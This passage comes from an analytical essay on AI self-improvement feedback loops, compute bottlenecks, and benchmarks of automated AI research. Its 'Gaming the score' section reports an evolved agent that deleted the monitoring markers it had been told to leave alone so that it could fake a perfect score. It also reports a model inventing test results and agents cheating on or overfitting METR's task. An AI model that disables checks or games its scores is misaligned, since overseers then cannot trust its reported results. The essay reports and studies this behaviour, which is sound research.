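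The model also does not suit a world in which AI can do all of the research. If no human-only tasks remained, the capability condition would disappear, and efficiency returns alone would determine whether adding AI researchers was enough to sustain an explosion. The estimate of those returns, 1.07, is just above the threshold, but its interval extends well below it.

This analysis considers only research labor. Tadepalli's model uses compute to run AI researchers but assumes they need none to test their ideas. In contrast, Whitfill and colleagues, who supplied the estimate of software's share, have a model in which experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. That rules out a software intelligence explosion, however numerous or capable the AI researchers are. Meeting both of Tadepalli's conditions is therefore enough only if AI researchers can keep making discoveries without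 ever more compute for experiments.

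## Would a fixed supply of compute stop the loop?

Theory rarely shows whether a new training method will help, so AI researchers would have to test their ideas in experiments. If a company had a million AI researchers and the same chips as before, most of them might spend their time waiting for chips to run their experiments. As ideas got harder to find, each improvement would take more experiments, and progress would slow however many researchers the company added.

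AI companies spend heavily on experiments and related work. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that the share was also small at two Chinese companies, Z.ai (12%) and MiniMax (23%). But heavy spending on experiments doesn't necessarily make them a bottleneck. A company might run many experiments because they are useful at the current price, but might manage with fewer if it had much better researchers.

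### How far labor can replace compute

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity formula:

Research speed = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labor, both relative to today's level. The weight α is 0.5 in the examples here. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well labor and compute can replace each other. It equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute instead of between research tasks. If ρ is below zero, labor and compute are complements, and a shortage of compute caps research speed.

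Suppose ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1. With ten times as much labor, L^ρ falls from 1 to 0.63, and research goes 2.8 times as fast. As labor grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and labor's half of the sum disappears, leaving 0.5 raised to the power of −5, which is 32. Research can therefore never go more than 32 times as fast as today, no matter how many AI researchers there are.

| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
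|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Any ceiling rules out lasting acceleration, because near the ceiling extra labor adds almost no research effort, while every gain in efficiency still makes the next one harder to find. If ρ is zero, there is no ceiling, but a 1% increase in labor raises research effort by only 0.5%, so lasting acceleration requires r to exceed 2 instead of 1.

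A fast takeoff would still be possible if the ceiling on research speed were 32 times today's pace. A company would then do 32 years of today's research in one year, though it would make less progress than that suggests because ideas would get harder to find. A ceiling of twice today's pace would leave little to worry about.

### Is AI research like manufacturing?

Economists' estimates of ρ for labor and capital range from −1.2 to −0.15. One estimate for US manufacturing is about −0.4, which puts the ceiling at roughly 6. Researchers at Epoch AI used that figure to argue that bottlenecks could stop a software intelligence explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

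In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that such estimates are a poor guide to AI research because they often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas a takeoff could raise it a thousandfold or more. He is right that nobody has tested the formula over such a range, but this means the real ceiling could be either lower or higher than the estimates imply.

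Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize around a new mix of labor and capital. He thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since they would have to run experiments to find out whether their new ways of working were any good.

His most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train the same test model with half the compute and run twice as many tests. If running AI researchers also becomes twice as efficient, K and L both double, and research speed doubles whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling rises with efficiency, and the loop can accelerate if r is above one, just as it could without a bottleneck.

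But more efficient algorithms don't allow more experiments if test models have to grow along with the largest models. If a useful experiment always takes 1% of the company's compute, the company can run only a hundred at a time, however efficient its algorithms become. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade. The number of experiments close to that size must therefore have fallen, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

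Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls this a fair point but suspects it overlooks how much "small" experiments have grown. Leading companies now run them on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to identify ideas that work at full size. The number of researchers also rose over the decade, which could have hidden a slowdown. So the record suggests that researchers can learn from experiments well below full size, but it doesn't show how small those experiments can be.

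Davidson also argues that economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. Eight guesses aren't much evidence, but better researchers would plausibly waste less compute, for example by stopping hopeless experiments early. A company could also focus on the kind of research that needs the least compute, such as improving the software around a model.

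Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. According to Forethought, values in that range give similar results until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But the table suggests the difference matters sooner, because with a thousand times the labor, research goes 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2.

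He gives a 10–40% chance that software could provide the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year, without new hardware. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, expects strong bottlenecks but still gives a similar outcome about a 15% chance. Their estimates are closer than their arguments might suggest.

### Opposite answers from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ using data from AI companies instead of factories. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 yearly observations.

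The method relies on how companies respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers during this period. If compute can replace labor, companies should have shifted their budgets toward compute. If the two are complements, companies should have spent a growing share on researchers to make use of the cheap compute. The share going to compute rose. For every 1% increase in wages relative to compute prices, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%, so σ is 2.58, which is far above one and implies no ceiling.

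Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests they couldn't replace them with labor. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

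If σ is below one, the model allows a software intelligence explosion only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, partly because it would mean human researchers could produce an explosion on their own.

There is some reason to prefer the second version. Accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. But the second version also relies more heavily on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

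The estimate of 2.58 isn't secure either. It falls to 1.49 using only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 using a different calculation of compute prices. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. With equal weights on labor and compute, 0.89 would mean a ceiling of roughly 300, which is high enough to matter only late in a takeoff.

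Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, wrote in 2026 that it isn't obvious what the formula for AI research looks like. They would rather measure directly how much research speeds up as AI becomes more capable, and they ask AI companies to publish how much compute they spend on experiments in each area over time.

### Gains that need large training runs

A shortage of compute could also limit how much a good idea helps after it is discovered, because some algorithms save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

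*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this with Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design they replaced. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Extending these trends to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining improvements together contribute a factor of only 2.6.

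Suppose a self-improving model's capability equals its compute multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or its compute, whichever is smaller.

| Algorithms | Compute | Capability | Capability per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 400 | 20 |

Doubling the quality of the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability. Raising it further to 40 does nothing because compute is now the smaller number. If the company then doubles its compute, capability quadruples and capability per unit of compute doubles. The increase per unit looks like algorithmic progress even though nobody has invented anything new.

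The real relationship is smoother, but measurements of progress can mislead in the same way. The paper considers a series of increasingly large Transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model at a time. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% per year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so their growth rate against that baseline is zero. The 63% growth comes entirely from larger training runs and would stop if the supply of compute stopped growing.

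Most estimates of r are calculated as if all measured progress came from research. If part of that progress came from growing training runs, the true returns to research are lower than those estimates. For this reason Ho, in the article for Epoch AI, came to consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, despite also concluding that software had been improving faster than previously estimated.

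The size of the correction is very uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the largest 2023 runs, so most of the 3,360-fold gain is an extrapolation. They also leave out post-training and don't test improvements in data. Ho notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is probably the main reason. Better data may be a way around this bottleneck, unless it also helps most in large runs.

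Small experiments can also mislead researchers about which ideas to pursue. Josephson and his team reviewed several families of language models and tested some common techniques on a small model with 165 million parameters. Three techniques that work at any size together made training about 3.5 times as efficient, while the team estimated that the Transformer made it 10 to 50 times as efficient in large models. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, seemed of little use when researchers introduced it in 2019 because the models they tested were too small to run short of memory.

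Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of the historical gain came from ideas that need large amounts of compute. That figure depends heavily on how his team classified a few innovations, especially the Transformer, and they didn't test each one at several model sizes. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has also described many ideas that looked good in small models but not in large ones.

However, a fixed supply of compute can still be large. A leading company that stopped buying chips could still test ideas in very large models, and an algorithm as important as the Transformer would be useful at its existing scale. But the company would lose the automatic gains from using old ideas in ever-larger runs. To keep the same pace, its AI researchers would have to replace those gains with new discoveries.

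### Getting more from each experiment

If compute for experiments is scarce, the amount researchers learn from each experiment is an obvious thing to optimize. Doubling it has the same effect in the formula as doubling K. With a ρ of −0.2, this would raise the ceiling on research speed from 32 to 64.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 AI models choose experiments. It used eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and adapting existing models, and the details were kept secret so that developers couldn't train on them. In each run, the model being tested decides which experiments to do and interprets the results. A separate AI, the same in every run, writes the code, so that skill at choosing experiments can be separated from skill at programming. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, or 120 hours overall.

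Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in choosing experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

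This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores, measured against the experts' scores, have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because progress usually slows during a run, so raising the score even slightly can take many more hours of computing.

None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. None of the human solutions did either, so this isn't evidence that the experts were more original. Most of the experts' solutions, and most of the stronger AI ones, combined known methods. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that AI can use a small compute budget efficiently, but little evidence about whether it could discover a successor to the Transformer. Experiments on a single chip are also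 too small to reveal ideas that help only in large training runs.

The tasks came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check, while the strongest experts first measured how much results varied and ignored any improvement smaller than that.

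More thinking might replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The total cost rose by 53%. With a fixed supply of chips, the extra reasoning would also take compute from other uses.

TasteVal gives models a problem to work on, so it doesn't test whether they can choose one worth solving. A separate benchmark, Anthropic's TASTE, comes closer, because models must predict which of several AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers' verdicts 60% of the time, while Anthropic estimates that an experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. The researchers could be wrong about which project would succeed, but the results suggest that models are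 further behind them at choosing problems than at choosing experiments.

A one-time gain in efficiency raises the limit on progress but doesn't keep the loop going. If experiments are the only bottleneck and keep needing the same amount of compute, the loop continues only if each 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI enough better at choosing experiments to produce the next improvement. With an r of 1.2, AI would have to get at least 0.83% more from each experiment.

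Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the model by Cunningham and colleagues and found that the loop could sustain itself over most of the plausible range if AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would not sustain itself whenever experiments took more than about 30% of spending, as they probably do at companies that spend most of their research budgets on compute. The calculation also assumes that models get better at choosing experiments as quickly in a large laboratory as they have on one chip.

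## What do today's self-improving systems optimize?

TasteVal gave its models problems with a quick, automatic score, and nearly all the systems that already improve some part of AI development also depend on such a score. People choose the score, and an AI then proposes hundreds or thousands of changes to a program and keeps the ones that improve the score. These gains add to the feedback multiplier only if they make the AI better at finding the next gain, and some systems' gains do this much more than others.

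### AlphaEvolve: small savings at a large scale

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves programs through a kind of evolution. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. Two Gemini models read earlier versions with their scores and suggest edits. The system runs and scores each edited program, then uses good and varied versions to prompt further suggestions.

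AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. This was the first improvement in that setting in 56 years, since Volker Strassen published a method in 1969 that uses 49.

The gains for AI development were more mundane. AI models rely on kernels, small programs that each carry out a basic operation on a chip. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve made an important Gemini kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, according to Google Cloud.

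AlphaEvolve works better with better models, so cheaper Gemini training feeds back into it. But the effect is small, because at the usual estimate of threefold progress per year, algorithms become 1% more efficient about every three days. Google DeepMind also reported that tuning a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. This speedup probably matters more, because it shortens each cycle and frees engineers for other problems.

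People still had to decide what to score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules led the system to valid solutions. Faster runs would help with the trial and error, but someone would still have to recognize a valid solution.

By 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve in production and selling access to it, according to a summary on daily.dev. One customer, the payments company Klarna, doubled the training speed of a transformer. Google's own saving was only 1%, probably in part because its engineers had already tuned their code heavily.

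### An agent that edits its own code

AlphaEvolve usually improves programs other than itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that edits its own code. The agent is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most real changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests them instead.

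The agent can edit the code around its language model, such as its tools and workflow, but the model itself never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then gives the new version a programming test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

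After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks, up from 20%, on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for example, to replace a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts and pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better agents were better at making improvements. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, so the improver never became a better programmer. Scores rose at first but soon leveled off, while the version that edited itself kept improving. This is good evidence that the loop's multiplier was above zero, though it could still have been far below one. We can't tell from the test score, because it has a maximum of 100%.

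Some of the gains carried over to a newer model. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code raised the model's SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. But an agent evolved on a different benchmark, Polyglot, scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original agent.

The biggest limitation is that the model is frozen. Better tools help a model use the abilities it has, but eventually there is little left to gain from them. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for future work because it takes so much computing, so their loop changed only the parts of the system that need less.

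Later systems have changed the target or made more of the process editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by the "metaproductivity" of a clade (an agent and its descendants). Metaproductivity is closer to the feedback multiplier than an ordinary test score is, because an agent with mediocre results can do well on it if its descendants are excellent. In Hyperagents, another 2026 system, agents can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this brought gains across different domains.

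### Training a small model faster

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a much simpler system, autoresearch. An agent edits the training code of a model about the size of GPT-2, trains the model for about five minutes on one chip, and checks how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes over two days and found about 20 that worked. Together these cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's performance by about 11%, or roughly half a percent each.

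Many of these changes adjusted existing settings, and some only changed the random seed, which sets the starting point for a program's random choices. Karpathy considered the improvements real and hadn't found them by hand, but he didn't think they were groundbreaking research yet.

The agent was no better at research after two days, because it had improved a different, far weaker model. The agent would benefit only if the company that makes its underlying model found that the same changes help at a much larger scale.

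In July, METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already optimized the code heavily. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the top contributors and had an AI estimate the effort behind each record. METR concluded that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500.

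METR then let six models work on the problem, spending up to $10,000 per run on AI fees and chips. It summarized each result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers make equal progress. Agents are better value than people only below that budget.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR ran their solutions again. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. These gains are about as large as one or two typical human contributions. At METR's assumed wage of $150 per hour, the longest horizon, $3,300, pays for 22 hours of human work.

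The horizons depend heavily on what a human improvement costs, which METR could estimate only roughly.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The human contributors had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute. METR thinks that its setup wasted money on experiments, but that fixing this wouldn't have let the agents find much larger improvements.

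As contributors cut the training time from three minutes to a minute and a half, each further 1% reduction took about the same effort. In Jones's law, this means that β is close to zero, so ideas weren't getting noticeably harder to find. If that were true of AI research in general, r would be far above one, which would support the case for a fast takeoff. But the effort figures are very rough, and METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

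The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the agents' results underwhelming, but notes that newer models could change that assessment. This may already have happened, since Claude Opus 5.5, which METR didn't test, chose experiments in TasteVal more efficiently than the best human experts.

### Why the targets are so easy to measure

An automatic score lets an AI be wrong most of the time. Autoresearch could discard about 680 of its 700 changes without anybody looking at them. The run lasted two days, but a person spending 15 minutes judging each of the 700 changes would have needed 175 hours, or more than four working weeks.

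Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the need for automatic scoring also limits AlphaEvolve, because it rules out tasks that require manual experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as in reducing the cost of running a model. They expect less help with model architectures, which take many resources to check. So developers may automate the research that is easiest to score, even if it adds little to the multiplier.

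Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability of improving algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capability has to be in the feedback loop, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while other abilities lag far behind, as in Chalmers' example of an explosion in programming ability.

Suppose efficiency starts growing twice as fast, but each 1% gain adds only a third as much to broad capabilities as it did before. Broad capabilities would then grow a third more slowly. This could happen if only some kinds of work had good training data. Those might still include much of mathematics and programming, where faster progress would be a big change in itself.

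Self-improvement can also stop if AI research needs broad abilities and the system gets better only at narrow tasks. Research includes deciding which problems are worth optimizing, and an AI trained mainly to raise scores might not get better at that.

### The apples a robot can reach

Cunningham and Shetty offer a simple model of why an agent's early success may not last. In their model, possible improvements are apples on a tree, and an AI agent is a robot that can reach only the lower ones.

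Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 30 of them within a robot's reach. Each day the robot picks 90% of the apples it can still reach. A person working on an identical tree picks 5% of all the apples that remain. On the first day the robot picks 27 apples and the person picks 5. But the robot picks only 2.7 on the second day and can never pick more than 30, so the person's total passes the robot's on day seven. METR based its expenditure horizon partly on this pattern.

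When both work on the same tree, the general formula is:

Share of apples left = s × e^(−h−a) + (1−s) × e^(−h)

Here s is the share of apples within the robot's reach, h is the human's effort multiplied by the human's picking speed, and a is the robot's effort multiplied by the robot's picking speed. The robot's effort appears only in the first term, so no amount of it affects the apples higher up.

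The model explains why an agent that does a week of human work for very little money won't do two weeks of work if it is run twice. The second run mostly looks for improvements that the first has already found. A company should therefore use agents until their returns fall to those of human researchers, then go back to people until a better AI comes out. Each new AI brings a one-time jump in progress, whereas in many other models of AI research, better AI speeds up all later research.

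When a self-improving AI finds improvements, they also make the next system better at finding more. Suppose one extra unit of capability brings three new improvements within reach, and each adds 0.4 units to the next system's capability. Each unit then leads to another 1.2, and the process can sustain itself. If only two improvements come within reach, each unit leads to another 0.8, and the process fades. This feedback multiplier therefore depends on how many improvements lie just beyond what current AI can find, and nobody has measured that for AI research.

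AI models are getting better at finding improvements to AI training code. Starting from the same NanoGPT code, GPT-5 found no real improvement, while Claude Opus 4.8 found one of 1.5%. But this doesn't show how strongly better AI speeds up further AI progress, since human researchers and larger computing budgets also made the newer model better.

The model may overestimate how quickly agents run out of improvements they can find. It assumes that human discoveries don't create new work for agents, but a new architecture comes with dozens of settings to tune. The model also leaves out the help that AI gives human researchers, who might find harder improvements with it.

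### Making one part free

Agents may also improve one part of AI development while another stays the same, as in the earlier example of a two-step training method. Suppose each step costs $50 million. If AI makes the first step ten times as efficient, the total cost falls from $100 million to $55 million. Even if AI makes the first step free, the total is still $50 million, so improving that step alone can at most double overall efficiency.

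The saving is smaller still when the improved part is a small share of the total. A 23% faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time, and even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that.

Individual parts can also have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency, so it can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms can improve much more. METR cites an estimate that training a model as good as GPT-2 took about 700 times less computing in 2026 than in 2019.

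Progress on a single step can cause a growth spurt. But once that step requires almost no resources, overall progress keeps accelerating only if the direct feedback from the step's existing efficiency to further discoveries has a strength above two. In Jones's law that strength is 1 − β, which is below one whenever ideas get harder to find, so the spurt ends unless AI starts improving the other step.

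Self-improvement could still produce a big spurt in efficiency. If AI could improve the parts that use 90% of a company's compute, and those parts had enough room to improve, efficiency could rise almost tenfold before the other 10% became the limit. Companies would also notice which part was holding them back and move people to work on it.

### Gaming the score

An AI can raise its score without making the improvement the score is supposed to measure. Zhang and colleagues documented a clear case while using the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When given very long input, the model sometimes made up a software test and its results instead of running one.

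To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code record markers whenever it used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using it. They hid the checking code from the agent and told it not to change the markers, but one version removed them anyway. The check could then no longer detect imitation, so this version got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, even though the model could still invent results. The best solution that didn't cheat scored 1.67.

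The Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to select high-scoring agents for modification, so the false score would also tend to focus later rounds on descendants of the agent that cheated. Hiding the checking code made such cheating rarer but didn't eliminate it.

METR also had to redesign its NanoGPT task after agents tried to cheat on early versions. Even then, some of their improvements were tailored too closely to the score. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model once the model was just short of the target accuracy. The maintainer of the speedrun would have rejected that change as brittle. METR estimates that only about 50% of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's came from changes worth accepting. Similarly, METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

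Gaming can bring a multiplier below one. Suppose each real 1% gain leads to another measured gain of 1.3%, but only 60% of that gain is real. The true multiplier is then 0.78. Developers can catch many false gains with more careful tests, as METR did by running solutions more than 40 times, but this takes extra compute and makes each round longer.

### Can narrow gains lead to general ones?

Optimizing for a narrow target can still produce a widely useful discovery. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small model as fast as possible. In October 2024, a contributor introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, which cut the training time by 21%. Developers have since used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the contest's model.

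Less original ideas can also produce large gains. In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 speedrun records, which together made training 31 times faster. Shallow and moderately difficult ideas accounted for a speedup of about 21 times, so an AI that could find only such ideas might still be very useful.

But most of the speedup came from using or adapting techniques that people had developed elsewhere. Ideas invented in the speedrun contributed a factor of only 1.6. An AI that mostly applies known techniques would eventually run out of them unless humans or AIs kept inventing more.

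Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR judged none of the four to be deep. This is only weak evidence that the agents lack originality, because recent human records looked much the same. One agent discovered that the code had been ignoring a setting for months. The changes in METR's later experiment seemed less original. The speedrun's maintainer described them as mostly "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

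Muon shows that a narrow search can find something general, but people did that search. An AI that can try hundreds of ideas in two days might make a similar discovery by persistence alone. The AI would still have to recognize that the discovery was general, and someone would have to test it in much larger models before the discovery could improve the AI doing the research.

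## Could better chips and higher revenue close the loop?

The systems in the last section mostly improve software. AI could also help design better chips, build more of them, or earn the money to buy them. Even if the multiplier from software alone is below one, or a fixed supply of compute limits software progress, software improvements could still be part of a larger loop that sustains itself.

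### Software, chip technology and factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and everything else that doesn't require more compute. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research at chip designers like Nvidia, chipmakers like TSMC and equipment makers like ASML, so the same factories can produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to running the factories, so the number of chips grows.

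Each loop has a different delay. Training a leading model takes about three months, though improvements made after training can be much faster. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but making as many chips as already exist might take a year. Building new factories takes years.

Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to automate the three kinds of work in the same order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip researchers often pass on specialized knowledge through apprenticeship, and they have to test their ideas in the physical world.

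The loops can combine into three types of intelligence explosion:

| Type | What AI has to improve | Slowest step | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Training models (months) | 50% |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Making a new stock of chips (many months) | 75% |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Building factories (years) | 90% |

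The percentages are very rough. They apply only if AI has already taken over all the relevant work and neither regulation nor conflict gets in the way.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain the reasoning behind them in a companion research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* They put r, the returns to research, at around 1 for software and around 4 for chip technology. For the chip figure, they start from historical data, in which doubling all the inputs to hardware research led to about five doublings of computing per dollar. They assume human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, which lowers r to 3. Then they double it to 6, because extra computing lets a company train more capable models as well as run more copies. Finally, they lower it to 4, because the easier ideas are running out.

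If we leave out the doubling, r is still about 2. The 60% worries me more. Using it assumes that thinking can substitute for laboratory equipment and test production over any range, but if the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of machines stayed the same, progress could hit a limit, just as AI research might with a fixed supply of compute.

For chip production, the argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. That gives an r of 1 without any improvement to the robots, and improving them raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower r, though innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. But the argument assumes that robots can do every job in the supply chain. If people still had to do some of the work, doubling the robots would less than double output.

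The r values of the loops can be added together, because the supply of AI labor is efficiency multiplied by computing power. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chips, so that neither loop could sustain itself alone. One doubling of AI labor then supports 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of computing power, which together supply 1.3 more doublings of labor.

The note gives the chip technology loop a 65% chance of accelerating by itself and the software loop a 50% chance. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one accelerates would be about 83%, which is higher than the 75% in the table. The lower figure makes sense because the loops could fail for the same reason. For example, all of them are weaker if extra intelligence doesn't help much with research.

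### Why two weak loops can sustain each other

Adding the r values works when every loop contributes to the same pool of labor. More generally, a gain in one sector can help each of the others by a different amount. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research.

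Here is an invented example with two sectors. As before, a unit is a fixed proportional improvement, such as 1%.

| | Further software gain | Further chip gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of software gain | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Each unit of chip gain | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Alone, software has a multiplier of 0.8 and chips have a multiplier of 0.6, so both would fizzle. But better software also helps with chip design, and better chips can run more AI researchers and experiments. If the process starts with a software gain of 10, the gains are:

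| Round | Software | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 14.9 | 7.5 |

The software gains shrink at first, then grow as the chip gains start to help. After a few rounds, both grow by about 20% per round. This growth factor of 1.2 is the dominant eigenvalue of the feedback matrix, the four numbers in the first table. Growth approaches the same rate whichever sector improves first.

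With two sectors that each have a multiplier below one, the eigenvalue is above one if the product of the two links between them is larger than the product of the amounts by which their own multipliers fall short of one. Here the links multiply to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the shortfalls to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the combined loop sustains itself. It would still do so, barely, if both links were only 0.3, because their product would be 0.09.

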